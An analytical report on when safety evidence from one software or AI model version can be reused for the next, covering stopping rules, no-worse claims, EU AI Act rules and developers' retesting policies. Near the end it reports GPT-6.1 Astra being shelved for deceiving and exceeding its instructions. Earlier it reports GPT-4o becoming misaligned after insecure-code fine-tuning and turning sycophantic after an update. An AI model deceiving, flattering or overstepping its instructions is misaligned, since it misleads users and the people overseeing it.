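An earlier paper, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997), deals with a test that the system fails. It describes discussions about the protection software of a real reactor, whose owner wanted to show with 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure on demand was below 0.001. If every value of that probability is assumed equally likely before testing, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure.

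Suppose the software fails on the 1,000th demand and programmers fix the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and require another 4,602 clean demands. This rule ignores the 999 successes, which makes it seem strict, but it also ignores the failure, which is evidence that the software is worse than its owner hoped.

Littlewood and Wright instead count all demands, including those before the failure. With one failure, the total has to reach 6,635, so a program that failed on its 1,000th demand needs another 5,635 after the repair. It would need 6,634 more if the failure came on the first demand, and 2,033 more if it came on the 4,602nd. Restarting the count is therefore stricter only when the failure comes after the 2,033rd demand. A second failure raises the required total to 8,402.

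This rule gives no credit for the repair, since it treats the program's failure probability as unchanged. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that the rule also doesn't allow for a repair that adds a new fault, as some of the operating-system fixes did.

Restarting the count is particularly risky when a developer can easily produce new checkpoints. A model that fails on exactly 1 request in 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of passing 4,602 tests by luck. If a developer tests 100 such checkpoints, restarting the count each time, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will pass, even if none of the fixes improved the model.

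### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the method to changes in a system's surroundings as well as in the system itself. It also gives several grounds for claiming that a new system is no worse than the old one. Engineers may have built the new system by better methods, repaired known defects, added an independent safety monitor, or tested it under harsher conditions than it will meet in service.

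In this version, the old system has completed a number of runs without failing, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the new system meets a required limit. In one example, the limit is one failure in 100 million runs. The assessor is 90 percent sure that each system is at least 100 times better than that, and 95 percent sure that the new one is no worse than the old. As the old system completes more runs without failing, confidence in the new system rises, peaks at about 460 million runs and then falls.

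The remaining 5 percent causes this. The worst prior puts all of it on a single case, in which the old system almost never fails and the new one just misses the limit. A very long clean record is what we would expect in that case, so the record eventually makes the case more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a prior absurd, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude it.

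*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the effect with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. Under this assumption, the assessor has the same confidence c that the new system is no worse than the old one, however good the old one turns out to be. More clean operation of the old system then no longer reduces confidence in the new one. But without any tests of the new system, even an unlimited clean record of the old one can raise confidence in the new one only to c.

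Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 demands, c is 0.95, and the assessor is initially 80 percent sure that the new system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. After 1,000 tests of the new system without a failure, the assessor can be about 91 percent confident that it meets the limit. If the old system also has an unlimited failure-free record, that confidence rises to about 98 percent.

Whether AI developers can make this assumption depends on what they changed. If they add a filter that only blocks outputs, without changing the weights, any harmful output that gets past the filter would also have been released without it. The improvement then holds however good the old system was, apart from a small chance that the filter has a design error.

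If a model is retrained from scratch, and the old and new versions are independent products of the same recipe, each is equally likely to be the better one. But if the old version was better than 90 percent of what the recipe produces, the new one has only a 10 percent chance of matching it. A very good record for the old version therefore lowers confidence that the new one is at least as good, so the prior that looked absurd for a reactor is fairly realistic for a retrained model.

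### Discounting old evidence for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars raise this problem constantly because their makers keep updating the software and taking the cars to new places. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover both kinds of change.

According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), assessors often either pool old evidence with new evidence as if nothing had changed, or discard it. With a no-worse claim, they can instead give the old evidence less weight.

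In their example, a car has driven in a city all winter without a failure and is about to be driven there in summer. Hazardous scenarios make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. This ratio isn't constant, because the benefit of further winter driving levels off. The car's software is the same in both seasons, and they leave software updates to future work. An update would need a separate claim that the new software is no worse, probably held with less confidence, because traffic and weather records can't show the effect of changing the weights.

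*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) studies how fast a company can expand a fleet. It calculates a "confidence horizon", which is how much further driving has an acceptable chance of being accident-free. If the assessor is initially 92 percent sure that the software has no dangerous fault, and wants 95 percent confidence that no accident will happen, the horizon is five times the driving already done. A fleet of fixed size that has run for two months without an accident can therefore run for another ten.

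If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the horizon in calendar time is only about 1.45 times the period so far, because the larger fleet uses up the allowed driving sooner. The same would apply to an AI model with a growing number of users. But these calculations cover one unchanged type of car, so they would apply across an update only if the maker could also defend the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. Bishop and colleagues don't expect assessors to have much initial confidence that a car for ordinary public roads is free of dangerous faults, and they suggest starting from a small failure rate instead, as AI developers would also have to do.

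### A calculation for two model versions

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, and its developer has enough data to be sure of this figure. The developer retrains the model and tests the new version on a random sample of real requests, none of which produces a harmful answer. The table applies the formula for a known p to these invented figures to give the upper bound on the expected number of harmful answers per 10,000 requests. The last column shows the result of discarding the old record and treating every harm rate as equally likely before the test.

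| Clean tests of the new version | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | Old record discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,001 | 101 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 29 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A developer who assumed that the new version was the same as the old one would put 1.0 in every row. Before any tests, that figure is badly overconfident unless c is almost exactly 1. After 1,000 clean tests, it is nearly right at c = 0.9, where the bound is 1.4. Without the old record, the developer would need about 7,200 clean tests to get an expected rate that low. After 10,000 tests, the old record adds nothing because the new version's own record is good enough.

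Even a belief of strength c = 0.5 helps in the middle rows. A developer who can give an untested system an even chance of matching a model that fails once in 10,000 requests knows much more about that system than most developers would.

A claim that the new system is no worse than the old one can therefore justify reusing the old failure rate, but not the old list of faults or an estimate of how many remain.

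### Where the confidence would come from

Littlewood and colleagues chose their values of c arbitrarily and knew of no one who had put a number on such a belief. They suggest 0.5 would be a cautious value for an ordinary bug fix, since programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse.

An AI developer could look at its past updates. If none of k comparable updates made the model worse, and every long-run success rate was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next one won't either is

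(k + 1) / (k + 2)

Ten good updates in a row give c = 0.92, and it would take 98 to reach 0.99. Few developers have made 98 comparable updates. Real records also contain reversals, such as the rise in successful attacks from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The developer would also have to test each past update thoroughly enough to know that it was no worse than the version before it, which takes many tests when failures are rare.

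Developers also have an incentive to choose a high value for c. Salako and colleagues warn that picking whichever form of belief gives the most favourable result would be unethical and dangerous. An outside assessor could reduce this risk by settling on c, and the evidence for it, before seeing any test results for the new version.

### Attackers don't make random demands

A probability of failure on demand has a clear meaning only if demands follow a stable pattern. The reactor's owner had a simulator that could produce demands in realistic proportions. Demands on a language model are less stable because attackers search for inputs that make it fail, then share and repeat them. A prompt that ordinary users would send once in ten million requests could become common within hours of being published, and the failure rate would rise without any change to the model.

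Developers could instead define a demand as one complete attempt by a red team with a fixed method and budget. The no-worse claim would then mean that such attempts succeed no more often against the new version than against the old one. This unit suits deliberate misuse better, but 1,000 independent red-team campaigns would cost far more than 1,000 prompts, and the result would not cover methods that attackers invent later.

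Ordinary tests may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers systems whose failures can cluster because the inputs that cause them lie close together. In some scenarios, a run with no failures gives an assessor less confidence than a run with a few, probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while a run without failures may have missed the inputs that cause them. If the 1,000 model tests came in families of 25 similar prompts, with the modest correlation that Kaur assumed, they would provide about as much evidence as 294 independent tests. At c = 0.9, the bound would rise from 1.4 to about 2.3 harmful answers per 10,000.

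### A better average with worse failures

A new system can fail less often and still do more harm to some people. Koopman (2023) imagines self-driving cars that halve road deaths to 20,000, but every victim is a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen give this kind of risk transfer as one reason why being safer than a human driver on average isn't enough. A new language model might give far fewer mildly harmful answers but start giving useful help with weapons. Its overall failure rate would fall, so the claim that it fails no more often than the old model would be true.

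The developer could claim separately that each kind of harm has not become worse. But with ten kinds of harm and 99 percent confidence in each claim, the chance that at least one claim is false could be as high as 10 percent. The most severe harms are also likely to be the rarest, so they need the most tests.

Separate claims also require records that distinguish the failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. It finds that a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A log of model failures that mixes needless refusals with harmful answers would have the same defect.

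No-worse claims most strongly support treating the system as the unit of continuity when a developer adds a protective filter and keeps the same weights. In these claims, the developer's process also serves as evidence for c, though a short history of updates can't justify a high value. That history should include failures, because Littlewood and Wright suggest that assessors might reasonably expect less of a team's next system if its first one fails its test.

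## When regulators and developers treat two versions as the same model

Assessors have to argue separately that each update is no worse than the earlier version, but a law or a company policy needs a standing rule about which updates require new testing. Any such rule relies on something staying the same between versions, such as the weights, the amount of computing, the intended use, the tests or the developer. The European Union has detailed rules of this kind for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

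### One pretraining run, one model

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with large cyberattacks, throughout a model's lifecycle. But developers build models in overlapping steps, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the lifecycle begins when the large pretraining run starts, and whatever the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

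Under the Commission's rule, a provider that trains ten assistants from one base model has one model in ten versions. If it repeats the pretraining with the same data and code, it has a second model. The rule fits the results from the 150 small models better than one based on the training recipe would. However, those models failed alike only when their safety training stayed nearly the same, and the rule has no such condition.

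The rule is also unclear about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The Commission mentions distillation as a reason for defining "model" broadly, so a small model distilled from a large one might count as the same model even though none of its weights came from the original.

A version still has to be tested when it counts as the same model as an earlier one. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The lifecycle rule mainly settles who is responsible for a version, and it does that well. It would mislead only someone who thought "the same model" meant that old test results still applied.

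### The one-third threshold for other companies

A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed threshold applies instead. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the fixed threshold is a tenth of the relative one.

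*EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that the threshold applies only to these downstream companies. The original provider can use any amount of computing for further training without creating a new model. Whether the same weights count as a new model could therefore depend on whether a customer or the provider trained them.

Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. If a developer pretrained a model on 10 trillion tokens, a customer fine-tuning all its weights would need about 3.3 trillion more to reach the one-third threshold. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned might amount to 3 million tokens, about a millionth of that. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge,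 reports from its authors' experience that institutions have materially changed a model's capabilities with modest fine-tuning that used far less than a third of the original compute.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which it describes as forward-looking. A much lower threshold would impose a provider's duties on many companies that had made only harmless adjustments. But under the current threshold, a customer can make a model dangerous without taking on any of those duties.

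### What makes a model "similarly safe or safer"

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that providers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets out when a provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is the closest the EU's rules come to a claim that one model is no worse than another. The provider makes this judgement separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

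The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can skip this step.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
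3. Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the two models could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

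A provider that meets these conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk, either before release or during later monitoring. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

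The benchmark condition is a sensible guard against flaws that become dangerous only as capability grows, but it is harder to apply than it looks. If 50 answers on a 500-question benchmark flip between two versions, and each flip is equally likely to go either way, chance alone can move the score by nearly 3 percentage points. A provider would have to decide whether a change of that size is negligible. Two versions with equal scores may also differ in tendencies that the benchmark doesn't measure.

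The condition on known differences has a worse problem, because a provider that looks less closely will know of fewer differences. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so it could have truthfully said it had measured no increase. Samwald and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty and by including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour in the full assessment. But they don't ask the provider to state how confident it is that the new model is no worse. In the reactor calculations, a 10 percent chance that the new system was worse dominated the result until engineers had tested it.

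Small increases could also accumulate. The conditions do not prevent a model that qualified by comparison from serving as the next reference, once its own risks have been found acceptable. If each of ten successive models were 2 percent riskier than the one before, and each provider judged that immaterial, the tenth would be about 22 percent riskier than the original. Comparing every model with the same early reference would reveal the cumulative increase.

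### When the Code requires a new assessment

Samwald and colleagues require signatories to update a model's report, and repeat the full risk assessment behind it, when they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Their examples of such grounds include further post-training, new tools, more computing per answer, new uses, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If a deliberate change to a released model triggers an update, the signatory must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Signatories can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

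This list covers much that the lifecycle rule and the compute threshold leave out, as a few invented updates show.

| Change | Status under the guidelines | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| The provider repeats pretraining with the same recipe | New model | Full assessment, with possible exemptions if similarly safe |
| The provider fine-tunes on 6,000 narrow examples | Same model | New assessment if the provider has grounds to think its safety case is materially weaker |
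| A customer fine-tunes on the same examples | Customer normally does not become a provider | Nothing from the customer |
| The provider gives the same weights access to new tools | Same model | New assessment if this materially weakens the safety case |

The second row is the weak point because it depends on the provider noticing the change. Few people would have expected the insecure-code examples to have such broad effects. The Code does require quick, often automated tests at set points in a model's life. These might reveal such a change if they cover enough subjects.

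Under the Code, evidence that one model is dangerous applies to similar models more readily than evidence that it is safe. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is by itself a reason to reconsider, but a similar model's good record counts only if all the conditions hold. This asymmetry is reasonable because checking a related model for a known weakness takes little effort.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act appear to have left these rules unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the lifecycle rule or the one-third threshold. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still offered the July 2025 Code. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

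The amendments did add another rule about continuity. The law's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new deadlines. A system that keeps its design but gets newly trained weights could therefore remain exempt, unless regulators count retraining as a design change.

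### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Congress wrote a different solution for medical devices into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, divides a manufacturer's plan for changes into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second gives a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third is an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, separately and together.

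A hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might have a plan that allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 95 percent of strokes in a withheld set of scans. If a retrained version finds only 93 percent, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to make the program look for tumours, because that changes the intended use. Any change the plan doesn't describe falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new authorisation if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

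The plan holds the intended use and test protocol fixed and lets the weights change. Fixing the pass marks in advance prevents the manufacturer from lowering them after a disappointing result. But the program could find 95 percent of strokes both before and after an update, yet miss strokes in different patients after it. Unless the protocol sets a pass mark for each group of patients, nobody may notice if the update makes the program worse for one group.

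Congress also addressed drift. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. A manufacturer making that comparison must use the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under a plan. A similar rule would strengthen the EU's Code.

A full plan of this kind would be hard to write for a language model, which has no single intended use. The Commission considers it infeasible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do. Samwald and colleagues borrow part of the idea by requiring providers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would fail, and to outline how they expect to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office can check later updates against these statements, but it doesn't approve the updates in advance.

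### Developers' own triggers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the Code. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work fits the Code. Before the Code existed, each company had written its own rule for when to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities. The rules relied on "effective compute", the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

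| Developer and date of policy | Growth in effective compute | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | Six months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods |

If each new version used 1.5 times the effective compute of the last, OpenAI's rule would require new tests after two versions, Anthropic's after four and Google DeepMind's after five, unless that rule's other trigger came first. The companies presumably chose different numbers because nobody knew how much growth was safe.

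When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its policy required a comprehensive assessment only for models "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. Opus 4.1 had reached neither of the policy's triggers for a new assessment relative to Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic argued that no further testing was required. It ran some tests anyway and kept the same level of safeguards. The argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities, which usually grow with overall capability. But it gives little reason to think that the new version had the same tendencies as the old one, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change them.

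OpenAI moved away from a fixed multiple in April 2025. Its revised framework covers every new frontier model it plans to release, major changes in how it deploys an existing one, and incremental updates that prove unexpectedly capable. This is more flexible, but the company has to run some tests on an incremental update to find out whether the remaining tests are needed.

In 2026 Anthropic also used its earlier models' records, this time to explain the break-ins during its security tests. Those records may help explain the break-ins, but they had failed to predict them.

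### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

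OpenAI used its earlier models' record here as a standard for the new model to meet, which is much safer than letting the record replace new tests. GPT-6 Astra's results were only weeks old, and the step from 6 to 6.1 sounds minor, so a rule based on elapsed time or version number could easily have exempted the new model from new tests. But the new model would probably not have qualified as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, given its expected gain in capability and its known tendency to deceive.

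OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short note on the Journal's report, adds that OpenAI intended to use GPT-6.1's base model for further research. If GPT-6.2 came from that base model, the Commission would regard the two as the same model. The shared base model would be a good reason to test GPT-6.2 for the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, but it couldn't show whether GPT-6.2 still had them.

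Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act can cover models that a company never releases publicly. For example, the Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product it sells in the EU.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Outsiders can do little to check such decisions. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose those choices as decisions. A developer could follow every rule about comparing versions and still choose the comparison that makes the new version look best.

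The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after recent incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and computing figures itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare.

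### The practical case for imperfect rules

Testing everything again after every update would be slow as well as expensive. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. One team spending 20 business days on each of these four models in turn would have needed 16 weeks. Several teams could work at once, but few people are qualified to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

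Delay can also be dangerous. If a developer has a repair ready for a serious jailbreak, a month of compulsory testing leaves the vulnerable version in use for another month. It would often be safer to run a short set of tests for what the repair might have broken, then test more fully after release.

The rules are therefore most useful for deciding how much new testing an update needs, and least reliable when they let a developer skip testing altogether. The EU's rules make the pretraining run a good unit for assigning legal responsibility, but GPT-4o's sycophantic update showed that post-training can create serious faults without a new pretraining run. An FDA plan helps keep the intended use and test protocol consistent across versions, which suits a single-purpose device much better than a general-purpose model. None of these rules requires anyone to estimate how many undiscovered faults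 two versions share. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests caught the problem before release, which gives some support for relying on the developer's process as a safeguard, but also shows that the same process can produce a worse model within weeks of a better one.
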